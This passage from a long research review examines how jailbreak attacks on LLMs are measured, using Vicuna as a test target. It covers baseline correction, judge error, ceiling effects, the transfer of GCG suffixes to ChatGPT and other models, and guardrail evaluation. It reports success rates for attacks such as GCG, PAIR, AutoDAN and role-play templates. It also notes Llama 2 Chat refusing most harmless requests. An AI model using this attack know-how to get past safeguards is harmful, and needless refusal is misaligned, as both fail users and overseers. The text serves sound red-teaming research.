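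The low end of Vicuna's range is more plausible than the high end, which would require the suffix to turn all 12 compliant answers into refusals. The two percentages also refer to different sets of requests. On the 38 that Vicuna refused, GCG may have succeeded against Llama 2 Chat between zero and nine times (up to 24 per cent), so the ranges still overlap.

A simpler correction is to subtract the baseline from the ASR. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) do this for eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent on plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack, a "Resilience Gap" of 7.57 percentage points. They warn that categories with a high baseline have less room to rise. The share rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent for violent crimes, but fell from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent for sexual content, which had the highest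 baseline.

In the GCG example, subtracting the success rate without the attack gives 10 percentage points for Vicuna and 18 for Llama 2 Chat, which reverses the order of the raw rates. This makes Vicuna look more resistant than it is, because subtraction deducts the requests that Vicuna answered without the attack but refused with it, and divides by all 50 requests even though Vicuna refused only 38 of them without the attack.

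The same calculation gives bounds for the other seven attacks. The table's middle column shows the share of Vicuna's 38 refusals that each attack overcame. Llama 2 Chat's figures need no correction because it complied with none of the requests without an attack. All figures come from the rubric judge.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, raw ASR | Vicuna 7B, refusals overcome | Llama 2 7B Chat, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
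| Translation into less common languages | 6% | 0–8% | 2% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 32% | 11–42% | 30% |
| GCG suffix | 34% | 13–45% | 18% |
| PAIR (repeated rewording by another model) | 34% | 13–45% | 8% |
| Examples of compliance placed in the prompt | 44% | 26–58% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 64% | 53–84% | 0% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 64% | 53–84% | 0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 100% | 100% | 22% |

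For five of the eight attacks, even the lowest possible figure for Vicuna is above the figure for Llama 2 Chat, so Vicuna still appears weaker in most cases after the correction. The sampling error is also large with 50 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of the differences are statistically significant.

The comparison depends on the judge. Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, Vicuna complied with 15 requests when asked plainly and 45 under GCG, so the attack overcame 30 to 35 of its 35 refusals, or 86 to 100 per cent. Llama 2 Chat's compliance rose from 0 to 34 per cent. A wide gap remains after the correction, both here and with the study's third judge, a trained classifier, which gives 33 to 38 per cent for Vicuna and 4 per cent for Llama 2 Chat. Keyword matching gives the widest gap of the three judges,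 but it can count useless answers as successes, so it isn't necessarily the best evidence.

### Which requests, and how many tries

Vicuna's baseline compliance rate varies between papers. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0 per cent for Vicuna 13B v1.5 with a GPT-4 judge, while HarmBench reports 21.5 per cent for the 7B model. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which compares attacks on eight models, reports baselines of 52 per cent for Vicuna 7B and 31 per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat.

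The *JailbreakRadar* figures are high largely because of the questions it uses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a model could answer many of *JailbreakRadar*'s 160 "forbidden" questions without breaking any provider's rules. One example is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions about political activities. A high baseline can therefore mean that the target refuses too little or that the test includes requests that don't need to be refused.

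The baseline also depends on how many tries the model gets. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Many attacks make several attempts per request and count the request as a success if any of them works. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts will work about 63 per cent of the time.

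Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat each of the 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, unchanged, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80 per cent of them and the rubric judge for 50 per cent. One of the researchers read the answers and found successes for about 42 per cent of the requests. With a single try per request, all three judges had given a success rate of 0 per cent.

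So Llama 2 Chat's refusals are less firm than a baseline of zero suggests. However, the researchers describe their manual check as informal, and nobody has validated the rubric judge on these answers. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to record a false success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad answers would count about 39.5 per cent of requests as successes after 50 tries, even if the model never complied.

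They ran the experiment only once and only on Llama 2 Chat. Vicuna's rate would presumably rise with repetition too, so the result doesn't eliminate the difference between the models. It does weaken the comparison in the table above for attacks that had several tries, such as persuasive rewording, which had five, because the plain requests had only one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the plain requests as many tries as the attack gets and recording the outcome for each request. Those records would make bounds unnecessary.

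Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result from the *JailbreakRadar* questions. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each question 50 times, with high sampling randomness, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of the questions. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88 per cent with about 50 tries. The two studies used slightly different judges, and many of the questions were harmless, so the result is better evidence about how to test an attack than about how unsafe Llama 2 Chat is.

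### The ceiling effect

The clearest example of a ceiling comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG and compared it with AutoPrompt, an older method that searches for a suffix in a similar way but considers fewer changes at each step. Zou, Wang and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. They also optimised a separate suffix for each request and, in a harder task, tried to make the model output an exact harmful string.

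| Test | Vicuna 7B: AutoPrompt | Vicuna 7B: GCG | Llama 2 7B Chat: AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B Chat: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix, 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |
| Separate suffix for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |

On the new requests, both methods succeed equally often against Vicuna, but against Llama 2 Chat, GCG succeeds more than twice as often as the other method. Running only this test, and only on Vicuna, would have led to the conclusion that GCG was no improvement.

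A larger test set would not have helped much. On Llama 2 Chat, the odds of success were about ten times higher with GCG than with AutoPrompt (84 to 16, compared with 35 to 65). If GCG had the same advantage on Vicuna, it would succeed on 99.8 per cent of requests, compared with AutoPrompt's 98 per cent, a difference of about two requests in 100 that chance could easily hide.

Vicuna can still separate attacks that work from attacks that don't. Two other older methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on only 3 and 6 per cent of the new requests. It can also separate strong attacks from one another if the task is hard enough, as the exact-string results show. Whether scores hit a ceiling therefore depends on the target, task and judge together. But most papers measure only whether the model complied, and by that measure strong attacks on Vicuna often score near the maximum. *Break Me If You Can* (2026)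 left Vicuna out of its main results partly because it would have masked differences between methods.

### Four attacks on four models

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also lets readers compare Vicuna with commercial models. The researchers tested four attacks on Vicuna 13B v1.5, Llama 2 7B Chat, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and a January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. They used 100 harmful requests, about half of them new, and Llama 3 70B as the judge for every model.

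| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Public role-play template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly, based on the target's answers. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 have almost the same attack success rate under PAIR, as they did on HarmBench's contextual requests. For this kind of attack, Vicuna looks like a reasonable stand-in for GPT-3.5 but would be a poor one for Llama 2 Chat.

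Chao and colleagues ran GCG directly on Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, but on the closed GPT models they could only try the suffixes found on Vicuna. The 47 and 4 per cent figures are therefore transfer results, and are weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would resist a direct attack. The comparison between Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat is fair in this respect, because both were attacked directly, and the difference is very large.

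Testing only Vicuna gives the most misleading result for the role-play template. This template was the most popular prompt on a public website for sharing jailbreaks. It scored higher on Vicuna than any other attack but failed on every request with the other three models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it. LMSYS never patched Vicuna v1.5 in this way, so an attack can keep working on Vicuna long after it has stopped working on the products Vicuna is supposed to represent.

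Random search, which combines a carefully written prompt with an automatically chosen suffix, worked on all four models. Its success rate hardly depends on the target and is close to 100% even on Llama 2 Chat. The number of queries varies much more, averaging two on Vicuna, three on GPT-3.5, 25 on Llama 2 Chat and about 1,000 on GPT-4. These counts leave out the work of preparing the prompt and a starting suffix, but they show that effort can still distinguish models when success rates are similar.

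On Vicuna alone, the template and random search look equally effective. The other models show that the template is an outdated trick and random search is a serious attack. Testing only on Llama 2 Chat would have caused the opposite problem, a floor effect, because PAIR and the template both score zero there, although PAIR works on a third of the requests with GPT-4.

Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat differed in this benchmark in their system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, as well as in their training. Llama 2 Chat was instructed to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna was instructed only to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the system prompt alone materially changed ASRs, so some of Llama 2 Chat's advantage could come from its system prompt.

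Some of Llama 2 Chat's low attack success rate (ASR) also comes from refusing harmless requests. Chao and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and Llama 2 Chat refused more than 60 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for Vicuna. They note that some of these requests are borderline. Still, a model that refuses most questions about charity fraud, even about its history, will have a low ASR without being especially good at recognising harm.

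The choice of requests also affects how close success rates come to 100 per cent. Against Vicuna, the template and random search both reached 100 per cent on the 18 requests from AdvBench, but 84 and 82 per cent on the 55 new ones. PAIR succeeded on 83 per cent of the AdvBench requests but only 58 per cent of the new ones. Many papers tested Vicuna with AdvBench, so their results come from an easy target and easy requests.

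### A wider comparison

In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 11 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and a GPT-4 judge. Their averages broadly agree with JailbreakBench's. The average attack success rate was 77 per cent for Vicuna v1.5 7B and 83 per cent for the 13B version, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 33 per cent for GPT-4. For Llama 2 Chat, it was 31 per cent for the 7B version and 37 per cent for the 13B version.

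Vicuna's attack success rate is typical of the open models in this comparison. Qwen 7B Chat averages 74 per cent, ChatGLM3 77 and Mistral 7B 88. Llama 2 Chat is the exception, so the gap between it and Vicuna is partly due to Llama 2 Chat's unusually high refusal rate.

The averages conceal a strong ceiling effect. Six of the 11 attacks score between 94 and 100 per cent on Vicuna 13B:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-4 |
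|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed rewordings and encodings | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Translation | 100% | 2% | 63% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 51% | 2% |
| PAIR | 95% | 27% | 20% |
| GCG | 94% | 46% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer (automatic variation of templates) | 94% | 31% | 0% |

The success rates of the same six attacks range from 2 to 51 per cent on Llama 2 Chat and from 0 to 63 per cent on GPT-4. The attacks also rank in nearly the opposite order on the two models, with translation the weakest on Llama 2 Chat and the strongest on GPT-4. Replacing Vicuna with Llama 2 Chat would therefore spread the scores out, but it wouldn't necessarily show which attacks work against a commercial assistant. Part of the reversal may come from differences in access to the models, since the GCG figure for GPT-4 must again be a transfer result.

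Some attacks succeed less often on Vicuna than on other models. The nested fictional scenario worked on 17 per cent of requests with Vicuna 13B, 66 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 35 per cent with GPT-4. Attacks that hide the request in a cipher had an average success rate of 28 per cent on Vicuna 7B and 61 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat. A small model may fail to understand a complicated prompt. Maple and colleagues describe this as a capability threshold, below which a model gives a harmless answer for reasons unrelated to safety. A low attack success rate on Vicuna can therefore underestimate how well a complicated attack would work on a more capable model.

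Individual results from the two benchmarks often differ, even where their averages support the same conclusion. PAIR succeeded on 71 per cent of requests against GPT-3.5 in JailbreakBench but on only 19 per cent in EasyJailbreak, where it succeeded on 95 per cent against Vicuna 13B. The close match between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 depends on the set-up, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

Results for GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat vary even more. JailbreakBench reports a success rate of 3 per cent, Nguyen and colleagues report 18 per cent with their rubric judge, EasyJailbreak reports 46 per cent, and Zou and colleagues report between 56 and 84 per cent. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 58 per cent for a Llama 2 7B model, with a confidence interval of 51 to 65 that is far too narrow to explain the spread. These studies differ in their requests, judges and attack settings,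 so taking Vicuna's score from one paper and Llama 2 Chat's from another could produce almost any gap between them.

### Separating the judge from the target

High scores on Vicuna can also come from a lenient judge. Chao and colleagues tested six automatic judges on 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, labelled by a majority vote of three experts, and 100 harmless examples from another dataset. A simple phrase-matching rule was right only 56 per cent of the time and counted 64.2 per cent of the acceptable answers as jailbreaks, while Llama 3 70B was right 90.7 per cent of the time. In a separate test on 400 answers, Zhou and colleagues found that phrase matching was 66.75 per cent accurate and GPT-4 Turbo 93.5 per cent.

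Nguyen and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the effect of the target from that of the judge by changing one at a time. With keyword matching, six of their eight attacks score between 90 and 100 per cent on Vicuna. Those six range from 4 to 92 per cent when Llama 2 Chat replaces Vicuna and the judge stays the same, and from 6 to 100 per cent when the rubric judge replaces keyword matching and the target stays the same. The scores cluster near the top only when a weakly refusing target is combined with a lenient judge. However, the study doesn't fully document which answers each judge saw when an attack produced several.

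The translation attack accounts for the 6 per cent. It scored 100 per cent on Vicuna with keyword matching, but when the researchers read 50 of the final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

Even using one judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a model truly complies at the rate $\alpha$, a judge that recognises a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of the real successes and wrongly passes a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of the failures will report, on average,

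$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both comply half the time and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. If the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured attack success rate can be 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other.

Error rates seem to vary from one set of answers to another. Maple and colleagues found that their judge flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe in a test against human labels. If that rate applied everywhere, the formula would give an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent, but the benchmark reports rates of 11.08 and 18.65 per cent.

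The JailbreakBench judge could have a similar problem. Chao and colleagues checked the judge on 200 jailbreak prompts, 160 of which they had developed on Vicuna. The check is much weaker evidence of how accurately the judge scores answers from Llama 2 Chat or the GPT models.

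## Why attacks developed on Vicuna transferred to ChatGPT

Researchers can't run GCG directly on a closed assistant like ChatGPT, so they have used Vicuna as a substitute. They develop a suffix on Vicuna and then try it on ChatGPT, which is called a transfer attack. In the first large test, these attacks worked well on ChatGPT. A popular explanation is that Vicuna shares ChatGPT's weaknesses because it was trained on ChatGPT conversations. If so, Vicuna is a better stand-in for ChatGPT than for other companies' assistants.

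### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on Vicuna 7B and 13B together to find a single suffix that worked on both models for 25 harmful requests. They did this twice, from different random starts, and added two sizes of Guanaco, another chatbot built on LLaMA, for a third suffix. They then tested the suffixes with 388 other AdvBench requests on five commercial models, including the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

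| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix developed on Vicuna alone | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Suffix developed on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% | 1.3% |
| Any success among these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

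In the table, suffixes developed on Vicuna alone succeeded on only about a third of requests with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Even that figure is slightly high, because it comes from the better of the two suffixes. Readers usually remember the figures in the last row, or something close to them. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later passage gives 87.9 and 53.6 per cent for suffixes developed on the two Vicuna models.

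The rest of the increase for GPT-3.5 came from adding Guanaco and from trying more suffixes. In the last row, an attack counts as successful if any of the four suffixes works. That is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but it isn't comparable with a single attempt, for the same reason that repeated plain requests aren't.

Zou and colleagues tested PaLM-2, then the model behind Google's Bard, even more leniently. They set the GPT and Claude models to give their most likely answer, but kept PaLM-2's default random sampling, which produced harmful answers more often. They then checked eight PaLM-2 answers per prompt and counted a success if any complied. A success rate of 31.7 per cent on this test means that between 4.0 and 31.7 per cent of the individual answers complied, depending on how many of the eight succeeded each time. In the last row, PaLM-2 had up to 32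 chances per request and the other models had four.

Adding Guanaco raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent. A wider mix of source models may well produce suffixes that work more broadly, but only one suffix came from the four-model run, so luck could account for much of the difference. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success within Vicuna and within Llama 2 was concentrated around particular requests and particular suffixes. With so few suffixes, one unusually good one can change the results a lot.

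### How a student could share its teacher's weaknesses

The idea that a student shares its teacher's weaknesses comes from research on image classifiers. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and other classifiers often mislabel the altered image too. Zou and colleagues call it well established that these attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between independently trained ones. They cite a 2019 theory from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers rely on features that predict the right label but are easy to disturb. Models trained separately on similar data can learn the same fragile features, and a student trained to reproduce a teacher's answers is even more likely to learn them.

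For chatbots, let $L_S(s)$ measure how unlikely the source model is to begin a compliant answer when the request carries the suffix $s$, and let $L_T(s)$ measure the same thing for the target. Then

$$L_T(s) = L_S(s) + \bigl[L_T(s) - L_S(s)\bigr]$$

The search can make the first term small but has no information about the bracketed term. A suffix transfers if the bracketed term stays small too. *PAL* (2024), which uses an open model to guide attacks on closed ones, similarly assumes that success depends on how closely the open model's loss approximates the target's. It gives two reasons to expect a close match: open models often share a base model, and many are in effect distilled from the closed models under attack.

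Vicuna's training doesn't guarantee that it will respond to GCG suffixes as ChatGPT does, because its data contained none. Any agreement on these inputs has to come from generalisation.

A long search can also make the bracket larger, since it favours suffixes that exploit peculiarities of the source model. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this in the run with four source models. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the source models never went back up. Because of this overfitting, the suffix that scores best on Vicuna may not work best on ChatGPT.

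Some source models may also produce more transferable attacks for reasons unrelated to any teacher. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020), attacks on image classifiers transferred better when the source model had been trained for less time. Miller and Vosoughi attribute this partly to a smoother loss, with fewer local peaks where a search gets stuck. Vicuna's brief fine-tuning might have a similar benefit, but the analogy between an undertrained classifier and a chatbot without safety training is weak evidence.

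### The distillation hypothesis

In the combined results, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4 and Claude 2 than against the older GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues warn that this may not mean safety training was improving, because Vicuna is "in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT-3.5" and attacks developed on it may suit GPT-3.5 better. They suggest testing this by making similar distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other assistants, and checking whether attacks on those assistants become more successful.

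The paper's table gives the hypothesis less support than one might expect. Suffixes developed on Vicuna alone worked no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. After adjusting for requests that the models answered without a suffix, the suffixes overcame 33 to 35 per cent of GPT-3.5's refusals and 29 to 38 per cent of GPT-4's. The two models come from the same company and probably share training data, so GPT-4 may have inherited some of the same weaknesses. But the attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 only after Guanaco was added to the source models and the suffixes became longer. This was partly because the joined suffix often confused GPT-4, which responded with a request for clarification.

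The low figures for Claude fit the hypothesis better, but they may have another cause. Anthropic's chat interface appeared to screen messages with a separate content filter before they reached the model, and Zou and colleagues think this may have lowered the attacks' success rate.

The paper comes close to running its proposed test in one figure. The figure compares how well suffixes developed on different source models succeeded, on average, against a set of closed models. The most successful suffixes were developed on a group of LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs.

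The figure averages over the targets, so it can't show whether attacks work best on the source model's own teacher. If they do, the Claude-trained models should have an advantage on Claude, and Vicuna should have one on ChatGPT. The Claude-trained models' higher average could have come from a large gain on Claude alone, which would support the hypothesis. If they were also better sources for attacks on ChatGPT, that would be strong evidence against it. Either way, a model can evidently be a good source without learning from ChatGPT, so Vicuna's teacher can't fully explain why its attacks transferred.

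### Experiments with students and teachers

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, came much closer to the proposed test. They first compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 33 kinds of attack on 313 harmful requests. To measure how similarly two models represent text internally, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts each model placed near one another. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

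$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

When two models were highly similar, an attack's strength on one always predicted its success on the other fairly well. Less similar pairs varied, but attacks also transferred strongly between some of them.

They then made models more similar on purpose by training a student from one family on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They did this in three experiments, with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 27B as the teachers. The training data included none of the teacher's refusals, but it did include the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its ability to refuse.

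Similarity rose in all three pairs, from 0.28 to 0.42 for Gemma and its Qwen student. Attacks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, whether they came from a fixed collection or were GCG suffixes developed on the student. A student can therefore become a better substitute for its teacher by copying only harmless answers. On this account, the refusals in ShareGPT matter less for transfer than its tens of thousands of ordinary conversations.

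However, the experiment only compares each student before and after distillation, so part of the improvement could come from fine-tuning in general. Training the same student on a different model's answers would show whether the choice of teacher matters. The measure also includes only attacks that were strong on the student. If distillation made the student harder to attack, the attacks that still qualified might be better ones that would transfer well to any model.

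Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) report a less favourable case in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They built DistilLlama2, their own counterpart to Vicuna, by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on ShareGPT prompts with answers from Llama 2 Chat instead of ChatGPT. DistilLlama2 has the same base model as Llama 2 Chat and was trained on a large set of its answers, so the hypothesis predicts that attacks will transfer well between them.

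DistilLlama2 learned to refuse plain harmful requests almost as consistently as its teacher, Llama 2 Chat. An earlier version of the paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), reports that DistilLlama2 gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2 per cent of these requests across five test sets, compared with 12.0 per cent for Vicuna 7B and none for Llama 2 Chat. But after 100 steps of a direct GCG attack, the suffixes had raised DistilLlama2's rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, while Llama 2 Chat's rate had not risen.

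Suffixes developed on DistilLlama2 didn't work on its teacher, Llama 2 Chat, either. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 single models or combinations of models, including this student, and even the best transfer to Llama 2 Chat was close to zero. Sharing a base model and copying the teacher's answers was not enough to make suffixes transfer. But Llama 2 Chat resisted nearly every attack in this study, so the study could not have detected a small advantage for its own student.

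The two studies are compatible if distillation helps only with targets that are reasonably easy to attack. Angell and colleagues also counted the best of ten answers from the target, which makes partial weaknesses easier to detect. Distillation probably contributed to transfer to GPT-3.5 in 2023, but neither study measured how much.

### Other reasons that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable

Language models learn from much of the same text, even when one isn't trained on another's outputs. Zou and colleagues note that their attacks also worked to some extent on Bard and Claude, and suggest that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar sources. PaLM-2's result fits this explanation, though the scoring was lenient.

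Shared pretraining can't be enough by itself, though. Meade and colleagues used Vicuna v1.5, which has the same base model as Llama 2 Chat. They developed three suffixes for each of three combinations of source models: Vicuna 7B, both sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna with Guanaco. On average, these suffixes barely increased compliance in Llama 2 Chat or in four Gemma and Starling models, all of which were trained on comparisons between answers. The suffixes did transfer to Koala 7B and, less consistently, to a few other chatbots without that kind of training. Two other automated attacks showed broadly the same pattern.

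This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers tried the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to develop them. But their searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 for Zou and colleagues, and longer searches can overfit. To check for this, they repeated part of the original experiment with 500 steps, 388 new requests and keyword matching. They got similar results on the models that had been vulnerable before, and the suffixes still didn't transfer to Llama 2 Chat.

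They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is an exception, since OpenAI trained it on human feedback too. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations could explain the transfer, but so could weaker safeguards in GPT-3.5.

There is good evidence that GPT-3.5's safeguards were weak. When suffixes failed, a researcher working with Zou spent up to 30 seconds rewording each remaining request by hand, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. PAIR, which doesn't need a substitute like Vicuna, also got a newer version of GPT-3.5 to comply with most JailbreakBench requests. A model so easy to jailbreak will look vulnerable to attacks transferred from almost any source.

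The best way to separate the two explanations would be to develop attacks on several LLaMA chatbots that differ only in their teacher, then try each set of attacks on all the teachers, including GPT-3.5. If distillation is the cause, each teacher should be most vulnerable to attacks developed on its own student. If weak safeguards are the cause, GPT-3.5 should be the easiest target for every set. The original comparison is hard to repeat because OpenAI has changed its models since 2023.

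### Transfer to later models

Vicuna looks like a mediocre source in a recent comparison. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, developed GCG suffixes on 20 open models, nearly all with 100 requests each, and tried them on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

| Source model | Successes on Mistral 7B | Successes on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 47 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | 45 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
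| Llama 2 7B | 41 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 of 100 | 5 of 100 (direct attack) |
| Vicuna 7B | 23 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Suffixes developed on Vicuna had the lowest success rate on Mistral of those from all 20 source models. On Llama 3, suffixes from every source had low success rates, including those developed on Llama 3 itself. The Vicuna suffixes may have been weak, since they succeeded on only 5 per cent of requests to Vicuna, far below the rates in other studies. The Mistral results may also overstate transfer, because Mistral 7B often complies with plain harmful requests and could have answered many of these without a suffix.

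The study also found that the link between similarity and transfer depends on whether the models belong to the same family. Within families, more similar internal representations went with more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34. This doesn't show that similarity reduces transfer, because Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments all paired models from different families and still increased transfer. The negative correlation could arise because some targets resist all attacks, however similar they are to the source. Still, a similarity score alone is a poor guide to whether an attack on Vicuna will work on an unrelated assistant.

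Attacks developed on newer models can also transfer well. *Snare* (2026) compared three open models as sources and found that suffixes developed on Llama 3 8B transferred best to other kinds of model. This is further evidence against the idea that a good source must be trained on ChatGPT's outputs and have weak refusals. *Snare* also found that adding a small defensive adapter to a model stopped suffixes developed on the original from working, so even a nearly identical model can be a poor substitute.

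Closed models remained vulnerable to some transfer attacks in 2024. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average success rate on closed models of 42.7 per cent for GCG suffixes and 45.5 per cent for its modified version. The tests focused on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini models, and this average can hide large differences between models, like the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo in JailbreakBench.

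By 2025, attacks of this kind mostly no longer transferred to leading assistants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) developed GCG text on Qwen3-4B and tried it on seven other models. The success rate was below 2 per cent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7 per cent for text meant to work across many tasks and 1.9 per cent for text written for a single task. Within the Qwen family, the rate was about 25 to 36 per cent.

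That experiment tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so the rates don't directly measure refusals of harmful requests. It also used Qwen instead of Vicuna, and the companies have since released newer models. Still, the experiment and the Llama 3 results together suggest that a suffix developed on an old open model like Vicuna would rarely work on a current assistant.

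However, a low transfer rate is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. It can result from strong refusals, but also from an external filter, a patch against known attacks or a poor match with the source model. In JailbreakBench, GPT-4 Turbo resisted nearly all the suffixes transferred from Vicuna, but complied with most requests when the researchers attacked it directly with random search.

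## Defences and image-reading models tested on Vicuna

Researchers usually score a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate. Blocking a prompt that the model would have refused anyway does not lower that rate. Vicuna answers many attack prompts, so a filter in front of it can look more effective than it would on a safety-trained assistant. Defences that detect or amplify the target's own refusals can look less effective, because Vicuna refuses less often.

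### What a filter gains from a weak target

A guardrail is a defence that checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals without retraining the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 guardrail set-ups on Vicuna 13B v1.5 and on Meta's safety-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct. The nine attacks included GCG, harmful requests in Bengali and conversations that approach a harmful subject over several turns. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

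One of the attacks tested both models with the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which people had shared online. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 7B that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text, checked each prompt before it reached the model, so it blocked the same 43.7 per cent of prompts for both. Yet the attack success rate fell from 47.4 to 19.4 per cent on Vicuna and only from 7.8 to 6.2 per cent on Llama 3.

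The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a filter leaves the model's answers to the remaining prompts unchanged, then

$$\text{reduction in ASR} = \Pr(\text{model would comply}) \times \Pr(\text{filter blocks} \mid \text{model would comply})$$

Llama Guard blocked 437 prompts, of which Llama 3 would have answered about 16 and Vicuna about 280. The filter therefore gives more protection to someone running Vicuna, although it is no better at recognising harmful prompts with Vicuna than with Llama 3.

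Defence researchers have good reason to test on a model that is easy to jailbreak, such as Vicuna, because a defence can't show much improvement on an attack that already fails. *JailbreakBench* supplies ready-made attack prompts, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) used three sets of them to test a defence on Vicuna 13B. On Llama 2 7B Chat it used only one set, because the GCG and PAIR prompts had almost never worked there.

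### Whether guardrails keep their ranking

The table gives average attack success rates over all nine attacks for six of the guardrails Wang and colleagues tested. GuardReasoner is a language model that reasons about a prompt before classifying it, and Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier. GradSafe and Gradient Cuff use signals from the target model. SmoothLLM randomly changes the prompt and compares the target's answers.

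| Guardrail | Llama 3 ASR | Reduction | Vicuna ASR | Reduction | Rank of 13 (Llama 3 / Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | 62.3% | – | – |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 13.5% | 10.2 points (43%) | 15.6% | 46.7 points (75%) | 1 / 1 |
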